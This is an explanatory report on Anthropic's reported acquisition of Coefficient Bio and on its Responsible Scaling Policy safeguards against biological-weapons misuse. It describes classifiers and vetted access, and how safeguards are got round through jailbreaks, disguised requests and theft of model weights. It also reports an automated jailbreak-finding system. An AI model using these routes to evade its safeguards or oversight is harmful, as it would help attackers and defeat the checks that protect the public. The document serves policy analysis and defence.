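# Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio and its safeguards against biological misuse

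## What Anthropic bought and why biology tools carry a weapons risk

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops Claude, a family of general-purpose AI models. In April 2026, several news outlets reported that it had bought Coefficient Bio, a New York startup with fewer than ten staff building AI for drug research, for about $400 million in its own stock. Anthropic says its strongest models could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it promises safeguards against this in a voluntary policy called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company is therefore paying to make its models better at biology while working to keep part of that ability from most users. How well these two efforts fit together depends partly on what Anthropic bought, and partly on the fact that much of what helps scientists cure diseases would also help someone cause them.

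### The deal

The Information, a subscription technology news site, first reported the purchase on 2 April 2026 in Muppidi and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* (2026). The article relied on one unnamed person with knowledge of the deal, who put the price at roughly $400 million and said the startup's team would join Anthropic's healthcare and life sciences group. A day later, Newcomer's *Anthropic Buys Stealth Dimension-Backed Coefficient Bio in $400M+ Stock Deal* (2026) drew on better evidence, a letter that Dimension, a venture capital firm that owned half of Coefficient, sent to its investors. According to the letter, the deal was worth just over $400 million in stock.

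Dimension owned half of the startup, so it knows the sale price, but it also has every reason to advertise the result. It boasted of an annualised return of 38,513%. If it invested all its money when the startup began, eight months earlier, that rate implies a return of roughly fifty times its stake, or something like $4 million turned into $200 million.

Sources close to the transaction then told TechCrunch that the deal had closed, but TechInformed noted that those sources would not discuss the amount. The evidence for the price is therefore the letter and one anonymous person, who could have seen the same letter. PitchBook, a database of private companies, also lists the $400 million, but it may have taken the figure from the press.

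Anthropic declined to comment to Newcomer and had not answered Fierce Biotech's request for confirmation when *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* was published. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* reported that an email to Coefficient bounced, but that one of the founders already listed himself on LinkedIn as a full-time member of Anthropic's technical staff. The purchase therefore looks solid, and the $400 million is a well-sourced press figure.

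### What $400 million paid for

Coefficient had operated without publicity, and its website gave no information about its product. Newcomer reported that it was formally founded eight months before the sale, which would be about August 2025, while The Information dates its founding to "last fall". PitchBook counted six employees.

Two of the founders, Nathan Frey and Samuel Stanton, came from Prescient Design, the computational drug-discovery unit of Genentech, a biotechnology company owned by Roche. Both joined the unit in June 2022, according to their Genentech staff pages. (Fierce Biotech places Frey at Biogen, apparently by mistake.) Frey led a group of machine-learning scientists, engineers and biologists who worked on biological foundation models, which are large models that learn general patterns from biological data and that researchers can adapt to particular tasks. Buntz (2026),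 in *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push*, gives the fullest account of the pair and adds that Frey won an outstanding-paper award in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The award was for a method of generating candidate protein drugs. Stanton, who has a doctorate in data science from New York University, worked on experimental design, the problem of deciding which experiments to run. The two also co-wrote a 2023 paper on designing proteins with a generative model.

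The chief executive, Aris Theologis, had been chief business officer of Evozyne, a life sciences company, where he set up and expanded a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia. Before that, he was a vice president at Paragon Biosciences. Fierce Biotech names another co-founder, Joyce Hong, who had spent nearly five years at the drug company Roivant Sciences.

The Information described Coefficient Bio's platform, still in development, as one that would let AI plan drug research and development, manage clinical regulatory strategy (getting a drug through trials and approved by regulators) and identify "new drug opportunities". Later articles changed "opportunities" to "candidates". An opportunity may be no more than a disease that nobody treats well, whereas a candidate is an actual molecule, and designing molecules is a much more sensitive skill than choosing a disease to work on. The founders'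 research makes it plausible that the platform was meant to identify candidates, but there is no public product to confirm this.

At $400 million, a staff of "fewer than ten" works out to more than $40 million per person, or about $67 million by PitchBook's count of six. But Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in its funding round that February, so it gave up only about 0.1% of itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* points out that Coefficient had no publicly known product or disclosed revenue. It concludes that the price reflects what Anthropic thinks it can build with these researchers more than what they had already made, which seems right.

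Anthropic already had a product for Coefficient's team to work on. Claude for Life Sciences, launched in October 2025, links Claude to tools laboratories already use, such as the record-keeping software Benchling and PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. It was meant for researchers, clinical trial coordinators and regulatory staff, and Anthropic said it aimed to support the whole path from early discovery to a drug on the market. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, scored 0.83 on Protocol QA, a test of how well a model understands laboratory procedures, compared with 0.79 for the human baseline and 0.74 for the previous Sonnet. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who runs the life sciences group, told CNBC that he wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work to run on Claude. But Claude was a general model, and the package lacked specialist biology of its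 own. Coefficient's team had spent years building models specifically for biology.

### How the press read it

Reporters treated the purchase as a business story. TechInformed described it as adding a specialist team to an existing Anthropic programme, much as the company had bought two software startups, Bun and Vercept, to strengthen its coding and computer-use products. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly acquires medical AI startup Coefficient Bio for $400M+* (2026) counted the deal as the third in six months. The Next Web focused on the competition: Google DeepMind's spin-off Isomorphic Labs, Nvidia's billion-dollar laboratory with the drug maker Eli Lilly, and OpenAI's work with Moderna on cancer vaccines. It was also the most sceptical, questioning whether AI models in this field would produce real breakthroughs or stay "very expensive literature review assistants". Buntz called Anthropic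 a biotech company, "at least of sorts". Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) later supported that label, reporting in September that the company had built a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments.

The articles in SiliconANGLE, Fierce Biotech, TechInformed, The Next Web, BioSpace and R&D World (Buntz's magazine) do not mention weapons, biosecurity or misuse. Fierce Biotech did report a different problem, which was that the US health department had told its employees in March to stop using Claude, as President Trump tried to blacklist Anthropic from federal work. The omission is partly excusable because the reporters were writing quickly about a secretive startup. BioSpace remarked that The Information's source had not explained what Coefficient would add.

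*Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. In it, the company says that AI could potentially cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and the major infectious diseases. It also says that people who wish to do harm can misuse AI "to design biological weapons".

### Why the same skill serves both

Research is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August post about Fable 5, its top model for general use that summer, gives two examples. The first is live vaccines, which contain the living germ they protect against, usually weakened, so their makers have to grow the pathogen. The second is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood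 pressure crash in humans. Patients with high blood pressure need a gentle, controlled version of the same effect.

The vaccine is the better example of a weapons risk because the practical skill of growing a germ carries over to weapons work and germs can spread from person to person, neither of which is true of venom. Captopril better shows how little the early steps of a project reveal about its purpose. A chemist studying which part of a venom lowers blood pressure, and how, would ask much the same question whether the goal was a medicine or a poison.

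Protein design, the field in which Frey and Stanton published, has this property too. A guided generative model proposes new protein sequences and steers them towards a chosen feature, such as binding tightly to a molecule found on cancer cells. The same mathematics works equally well for a harmful feature. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Coefficient did anything except drug research, and somebody would still have to make and release a designed protein to use it as a weapon. Even so, Anthropic's August post listed molecular design, alongside virology and toxicology, among the dual-use topics on which Fable 5 would not answer. Four months after the reported purchase, ordinary users could not get answers from Anthropic's flagship model in the founders' own speciality, and Anthropic conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional drug development. The company has since opened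 a separate access route for biologists it has vetted.

The size of the risk depends on uplift, which is how much more someone can do with an AI model than with other available resources, such as textbooks, search engines and colleagues. A model that only repeats what is in a library gives very little uplift. Anthropic says its own assessments found that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to a malicious actor, which it describes as capabilities the person "could not find anywhere else". That description is a bit too strict, because someone might be able to find every fact in published journals and still save a year if a model explained which facts mattered and why the last attempt had failed. Uplift also varies a great deal with the user, since a novice may gain most from explanation and a state laboratory from speed. Anthropic has state programmes in mind too, and cites the US intelligence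 agencies' judgement, in their 2026 threat assessment, that several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

### How Anthropic tries to separate the two

Claude is Anthropic's family of models, and the number in a model's name marks its generation. Sonnet is the mid-sized line, Opus is the larger one, and Fable sits above Opus. As of version 5.1, Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable but has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted users. A biologist using Mythos may therefore get different answers from a member of the public using Fable, because the safeguards differ.

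Many of Anthropic's safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and trigger a block when they detect restricted content. When a classifier flagged a biology question put to Fable 5, the system passed the question to Opus 5 instead of simply refusing it. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Opus 5 has less biological knowledge, so it can give less help to a malicious user.

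Building a classifier starts with written rules about which content is allowed. Anthropic's staff turn the rules into training examples, train the classifier on them, and test whether it blocks the right requests. The classifier may block a harmless request, such as a student's question about how vaccines work (a false positive), or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Better training can reduce both errors, but making a given classifier stricter reduces misses and wrongly blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are very likely innocent, which it calls a safety margin, because it considers a blocked homework question a nuisance compared with the catastrophe that a missed weapons request could cause.

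People also try to jailbreak models, which means getting them to answer despite their safeguards, for instance through odd phrasing that the classifier has not learned to recognise. Engineers can test for jailbreaks and patch the ones they find. Disguise is harder to deal with. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, and in the captopril case there would be hardly anything to disguise. Because the wording of a question may not show what the asker intends, Anthropic has turned to checking who is asking.

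These safeguards work only while the model runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. The model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model on their own machines without a classifier and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The better the model is at biology, the more dangerous such a theft would be.

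## What Anthropic's safety policy promises about biological weapons

Anthropic sets out its promises about classifiers, vetted users and stolen weights in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in September 2023. It has revised the policy eight times since, mostly in modest ways, but the February 2026 revision changed the kind of commitment Anthropic makes. Before that, Anthropic had committed to hold back any dangerous model it could not adequately safeguard. It now commits to keep up certain protections and publish a lot about the risks, and it mostly decides for itself whether to hold a model back.

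### The original if-then design

The first RSP committed Anthropic to stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights if a model passed a certain level of ability, such as enough biological skill to help someone make a weapon. The policy sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, a name that echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because models that powerful were several generations away and it hoped to know more by the time they arrived.

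According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI policy institute GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The first big revision, described in Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), made the company's tests and required controls more flexible but kept the pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with the same pledge.

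Specific rules also let outsiders see when Anthropic broke them. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. These were small failures. Anthropic responded to the delay by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing lowered the quality of the tests.

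In its February 2026 announcement of version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the rules would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that rival companies would adopt similar rules. It had also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act. Some later levels would call for protection against attackers backed by states. Anthropic doubted it could provide this alone and hoped governments would be ready to help by then.

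### What the ASL-3 protections consist of

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They are mainly a defence against chemical and biological weapons, and were designed to stop attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise", not state weapons laboratories.

Classifiers are the main day-to-day safeguard. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for them that it called non-binding. The classifiers would score each answer as the model wrote it, so that the system could stop a dangerous one partway through. Slower checks would follow, in which a small model would screen the output and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model. Anthropic now uses its first Constitutional Classifiers, named after the written rules behind their training, as its benchmark.

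Access controls are for people whose legitimate work the classifiers would block. Under the 2024 plan, Anthropic could loosen the safeguards for a partner if it judged the partner trustworthy and the intended use beneficial. Vetting then replaces some of the protection the classifiers provide, so a mistake in vetting can allow misuse that the classifiers would have blocked.

Anthropic also needs to know whether the classifiers still work against people trying to get around them. Its own testers and outside specialists attack the system (red-teaming). It pays members of the public who find jailbreaks (a bug bounty), and it gathers information about what malicious users are attempting (threat intelligence). When someone finds a way past the classifiers, engineers retrain them on it. If that takes too long, they can change the model's standing instructions as a stopgap.

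The last component is security for the weights. In 2024, Anthropic planned to require more than one person to approve access to the weights and to grant that access only temporarily. It also planned to let only approved software run on staff computers, plant fake weights to catch intruders, and sweep its offices for surveillance equipment. Anthropic said many of these measures were already in place.

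On 14 May 2025, shortly before it switched the protections on, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat at this level involved large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft.

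That reasoning is sound for unskilled attackers, because most of them would fail and so the danger grows with the number who try. The reasoning is much weaker for a small team of experts, who would need only one stolen copy.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

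### Why Anthropic stopped binding itself alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the old text entirely. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change, and biology was its main example for one of them.

Anthropic had found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity". Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing quick tests does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large trial in a physical laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that a more powerful model is released before they finish.

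Anthropic kept its own promise despite this ambiguity, and says it applied the safeguards when in doubt. But the ambiguity made it hard to persuade competitors and governments to accept new burdens, because "we can't rule it out" is a weak argument. Anthropic's second reason was that governments had moved slowly and had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.

The third reason was that the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American think tank, which grades the security of model weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5. RAND describes SL5, which aims to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it said this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

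Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), rests on an argument about collective action. The company argues that the risk that matters to society is the total from all AI developers. If one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the careless developers would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

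The argument is partly right for biological weapons. Someone looking for help with a pathogen will go to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so strict rules at one company do little good if an equally capable model is available without them. But if Anthropic's model is clearly the best at biology, its safeguards matter a great deal whatever its rivals do. Anthropic also says it put the ASL-3 protections in place on its own and at reasonable cost. The argument is therefore weak against the ASL-3 promise, which Anthropic kept, and stronger against the expensive protections it had once expected to need later.

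Version 3 therefore lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The older policy had combined the two. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Two new kinds of document partly replaced the old commitment. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals with target dates, covering security, safeguards, the models' own behaviour, and policy. Anthropic says these are goals it will openly grade itself on rather than hard commitments. It can change them, but says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to meet it.

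One goal directly about biology was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks of Anthropic's chemical and biological classifiers that did at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, about three months early. It built an automated attacker and compared it with the bounties it had run between April and September, using the same eight questions and three generations of biological weapons classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

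This helps the defence because Anthropic can now find and fix vulnerabilities much faster. It is also a little alarming, because anyone who built a comparable system could presumably find better jailbreaks in two days than the bounty hunters found in months. However, Anthropic could ban an outside account that kept probing for them.

Other goals have had a more mixed record. Anthropic pushed back the deadline for a security project from May to September 2026 to free staff for other security improvements. It completed a report on how long it should keep customers' data, which affects how well it can detect misuse, and then decided not to set a follow-up goal. Anthropic explained each of these changes on the Roadmap page. Since the jailbreak goal came off the list in October, no goal on the public Roadmap has mentioned biological weapons, and the goal on automated investigations of misuse will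 start with cyberattacks.

Anthropic has a firmer obligation to publish Risk Reports, which the policy requires every three to six months. For each kind of threat, including both kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic must give its evidence about what the models can do, describe its safeguards, and assess the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, Anthropic has to acknowledge it, even if competitors' models are just as risky. The reports must cover all publicly released models, but they need to cover an internal model only if it poses notable new risks from misalignment or from automating AI research, so they may not have to cover a model that Anthropic uses only internally for its own biology work.

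Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each report and on any release that depends on it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors, must also approve the report.

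Anthropic also makes a weak promise about the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report. It commits either to keep its practices in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It can therefore change a safeguard and tell the public months later.

The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by how far a model can automate AI research, so a model could be extremely dangerous in biology without ever triggering the requirement.

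In practice, Anthropic has gone further than it had to. It gave the nonprofit evaluator METR a private version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), which has a section on automated AI research, along with other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This shows that an outside reviewer can disagree with Anthropic in public, but METR's review did not cover the biology chapters.

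Review may soon become compulsory anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research. The company based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Because the policy defines "highly capable" model by model, the stricter rules probably do not apply to Mythos 5.2.

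### The two weapons thresholds

The current policy has one threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, roughly those that specialists already know how to make, and another for novel ones.

| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
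| What the model can do | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists, from designing the agent to spreading it |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | Damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| What Anthropic says it will do | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and publish updates in its Risk Reports | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response |
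| What it recommends to the whole industry | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, with safeguards that are hard to jailbreak and precautions against opportunistic theft | Make the same case for well-funded, well-staffed attackers, probably with security around RAND's SL4 |

Anthropic treats the threshold for non-novel weapons as crossed. On its Roadmap page, it describes its most powerful models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds with such weapons.

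The definition for novel weapons is more demanding and more precise. It refers to a small number of specialists, by which Anthropic means something like a few hundred people in the world. Anthropic also says the model's help should be measured against a world where the best available AI dates from 2023. This baseline is sensible because if Anthropic compared each new model with the latest rival, every model might look like a small step, even as the whole industry became far more dangerous.

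The two rows on protections show how much version 3 changed. Anthropic's own plan is close to its advice to the industry for non-novel weapons, but far from it for novel ones. For novel weapons, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to withstand well-funded, well-staffed attackers, with security near SL4, the second-highest level on RAND's scale. Its own minimum is to apply ASL-3-strength protections to more topics, and the ASL-3 security standard of May 2025 did not cover sophisticated insiders, because Anthropic assumed the attackers would be amateurs. A plan of "at least" ASL-3 allows for better security, and Anthropic aims in its Roadmap to tighten its security by July 2027. But the policy does not commit it to reach SL4 before it releases a model that crosses the novel-weapons threshold.

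### Promises, expectations and aspirations

Anthropic's firmest promise about biology is that it "will maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections. At a minimum, it says its classifiers will be as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. That fixed minimum becomes less reassuring as the models improve, because missing the same share of dangerous requests does more harm when the model is more capable. However, Anthropic also says it will keep its measures "equally or more robust" over time.

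Even this promise is slightly less firm than it looks. It appears in a column headed "our plan as a company", which Anthropic explains in a footnote only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents. In one of those documents, the Roadmap, Anthropic first says that it "plans" to maintain the protections and a few lines later that it "can and will". A fair reader would still call it a promise, and breaking it would embarrass Anthropic.

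The procedural commitments are firm too, and outsiders can check some of them. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports on schedule, disclose that it has made redactions, and show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees. About once a year, it must also commission an outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures. For novel weapons, Anthropic promises in firm terms to identify dangerous routes and send recommendations to policymakers, but it sets no deadline.

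Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry continuously on non-novel weapons, but says it cannot guarantee this because attackers keep adapting. That is reasonable, since no company could honestly guarantee that nobody will ever find a jailbreak. On novel weapons, Anthropic does not even say it expects to meet the industry standard.

The industry recommendations are aspirations. Anthropic calls them its "north star" and says it will promote them through its example, research and lobbying, but cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

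Suppose Anthropic trained a model that could replace a top weapons specialist while the company's security was still well below SL4. The old policy would have required Anthropic to stop until it had adequate safeguards. The current policy would allow it to release the model after extending its classifiers to more topics, writing its recommendations for policymakers, and explaining publicly why the benefits outweighed the risk.

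The policy contains two commitments to delay, and both depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, it will also delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Both use the same definition of "highly capable" as the rule on outside review, so skill at biology alone would not trigger them. Neither applies when rivals are close behind and careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about.

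A third commitment does apply directly to biology. If a competitor introduced a much better safeguard, such as a classifier that caught more weapons requests, and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to do so, but would not necessarily have to delay anything in the meantime.

Anthropic can also change the policy. Its board approves amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect.

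### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Version 3.1 of the policy took effect on 2 April 2026, the same day The Information reported the purchase of Coefficient Bio. The shared date is not evidence of a connection. Anthropic said it made the changes because readers of version 3.0 had found two passages unclear, and neither concerned biology. The company clarified what it meant by AI doubling the rate of AI progress, and stated explicitly that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require it. A smaller change concerned how it uses internal feedback on Risk Reports.

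The passage on pausing allowed Anthropic to do what it was already free to do. In the current text, the company goes a little further and says that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even outside the cases the policy covers. It has since taken a similar step. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace.

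Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This partly makes up for the narrow rule on compulsory review, because the trust could request a review of the biology chapters even if a model doesn't count as highly capable.

Anthropic changed the policy's biology wording in version 3.3, on 26 May. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had defined the novel-weapons threshold to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The weapons had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic said it revised the definition to more closely track the threat it was worried about.

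The revision made the threshold easier to reach in one way and harder in another. The damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, where before it had to be far worse. But the model must now replace a kind of expert who is very hard to find, through every stage from design to release, where before it only had to help significantly. A model that saved a skilled team a year of work on an unprecedented pathogen might have counted under the old wording, but it would not count now if the team still needed to hire the specialist. Conversely, a model that could replace the specialist for a pathogen about as bad as COVID-19 counts now but would not have before.

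The new wording is probably harder to satisfy, because partial help is likely to come well before full replacement. But it is clearer about what evaluators should look for. "Significantly help" is vague, and Anthropic had already complained that its thresholds were ambiguous.

Version 3.4, of 8 July, did not change either weapons threshold. It revised the automated research threshold again and changed several rules for Risk Reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see the unredacted reports. Anthropic now guarantees this only for a group of at least 200, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. The company said that, as it grew, some information was too sensitive to share so widely. The precaution is understandable, but it means that fewer employees can check whether the public version omits something important.

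When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026, version 3.4 was still the latest. As of 19 October, the Roadmap still described the novel-weapons threshold as it was worded before the May revision, in terms of significant help to expert-backed teams and damage far beyond COVID-19. This is probably an oversight, but some models would meet the threshold in one document and not the other.

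## Anthropic's case for building biology tools and restricting them

Anthropic's reasons for training its models in biology appear mainly in essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and in public remarks by Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the head of its life sciences group. Its policy covers what the company will do with a model that has dangerous biological knowledge, but not these reasons. Anthropic believes AI can do more good in biology and medicine than anywhere else, and that the same abilities could help someone cause a catastrophe. It concludes that it should build these abilities, block the risky uses for the public, and allow those uses for researchers it has vetted.

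### The medical case

Amodei, a former biologist, made the case for using AI in biology in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that can work for weeks on their own.

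He accepts that greater intelligence cannot make cells grow faster, and that good data is scarce. But he thinks a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If a lack of ideas is the main thing delaying such discoveries, a huge supply of capable AI researchers might make them ten times as fast.

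CRISPR is a good example of a discovery that could have been made earlier if someone had thought of it. It is weaker evidence about biology in general, because Amodei chose his examples from successes, and a discovery that still needs ten years of slow experiments would not be among them. He calls the tenfold figure a guess.

Kauderer-Abrams has been more cautious about clinical trials. Dataconomy reported in October 2025 that he did not think AI could shorten them. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so companies need very large studies to measure the benefit. Both could be right, because even if AI doesn't speed up a given trial, a drug with a large effect would need a smaller one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei wrote that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulators, and he urged them to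 prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. His timetable therefore depends on regulators.

The results so far are much more modest, but useful. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that two Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. Finding a protein that binds is an early step in making some drugs, and it used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a brain tumour researcher who did his genetic analyses in about a tenth of the time they had taken before. His group checked the results independently. Neither result is a treatment, and in SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building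 Wet Labs* (2026), Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who runs the drug company Xaira, doubts that anyone will get a finished drug candidate at the push of a button "anytime soon".

### Why biology also worries Amodei most

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that biology is "by far the area I'm most worried about", because a biological attack could kill so many people and would be so hard to defend against.

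Amodei's main argument is that killing on that scale takes both motive and ability, and few people have both. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. Even skilled past attackers, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo, did not manage to use a contagious germ. Amodei fears that an AI model could give that ability to someone who has only the motive. He compares the help to technical support, with the model guiding the person through the work over weeks or months and fixing whatever went wrong. More speculatively, he worries that much stronger models could help create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that existing life might be unable to break down.

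Amodei supports compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which some sceptics cite as another way to stop an attack. But he notes that US federal law does not require it and that 36 of 38 suppliers in an MIT study filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He thinks the best objection is that violent people may not want to use germs, or may lack the patience. He would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become possible. But across millions of people and several years, he thinks the risk of a major attack is serious, and one could kill millions.

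This argument holds even if an attack is unlikely in any given year, but it depends on models removing the barrier of skill. Amodei cites Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

Amodei wants better vaccines, early detection and air purification to defend against biological attacks, and says Anthropic is keen to work on them with drug companies. But he expects these to give only limited protection, because germs spread by themselves while governments have to organise vaccination and treatment for whole populations. The case for building biology tools therefore rests mostly on curing ordinary diseases.

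### From two beliefs to a policy

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people could use it for other work, rather than withhold its strongest models from the public altogether. In its August post on the safeguards, Anthropic said that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

The same month, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. It was also working with the US government to set up access to the stronger Mythos models, and had enrolled the first life scientists. That work led to the vetting scheme it opened in September.

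Anthropic and its executives make the claims behind this approach in different places. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. AI can do more good in biology and medicine than in any other field. This is partly a forecast and partly a judgement about what matters.
2. The same abilities could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. This is empirical.
3. General models will become skilled at biology whether or not Anthropic pursues it. This is empirical.
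4. Anthropic can make its restrictions precise enough to stop dangerous work and let most useful work through, with vetting for researchers whose work looks dangerous. This is empirical.
5. A careful developer among the leaders lowers the total risk. This is empirical too, but nobody can observe the world in which Anthropic stayed out.
6. Anthropic should therefore build the abilities, block risky uses for the public and open them to vetted researchers.

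### Whether models would learn biology anyway

The timing of Anthropic's own releases is the best evidence that an AI company would need safeguards against biological misuse even if it never hired a biologist. Kauderer-Abrams told the SynBioBeta conference in May 2026 that Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to go through extensive biology training. Yet Anthropic had switched on its ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 a year before the conference, when Kauderer-Abrams had not yet joined the company, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help with weapons. Some dangerous knowledge evidently comes with general training.

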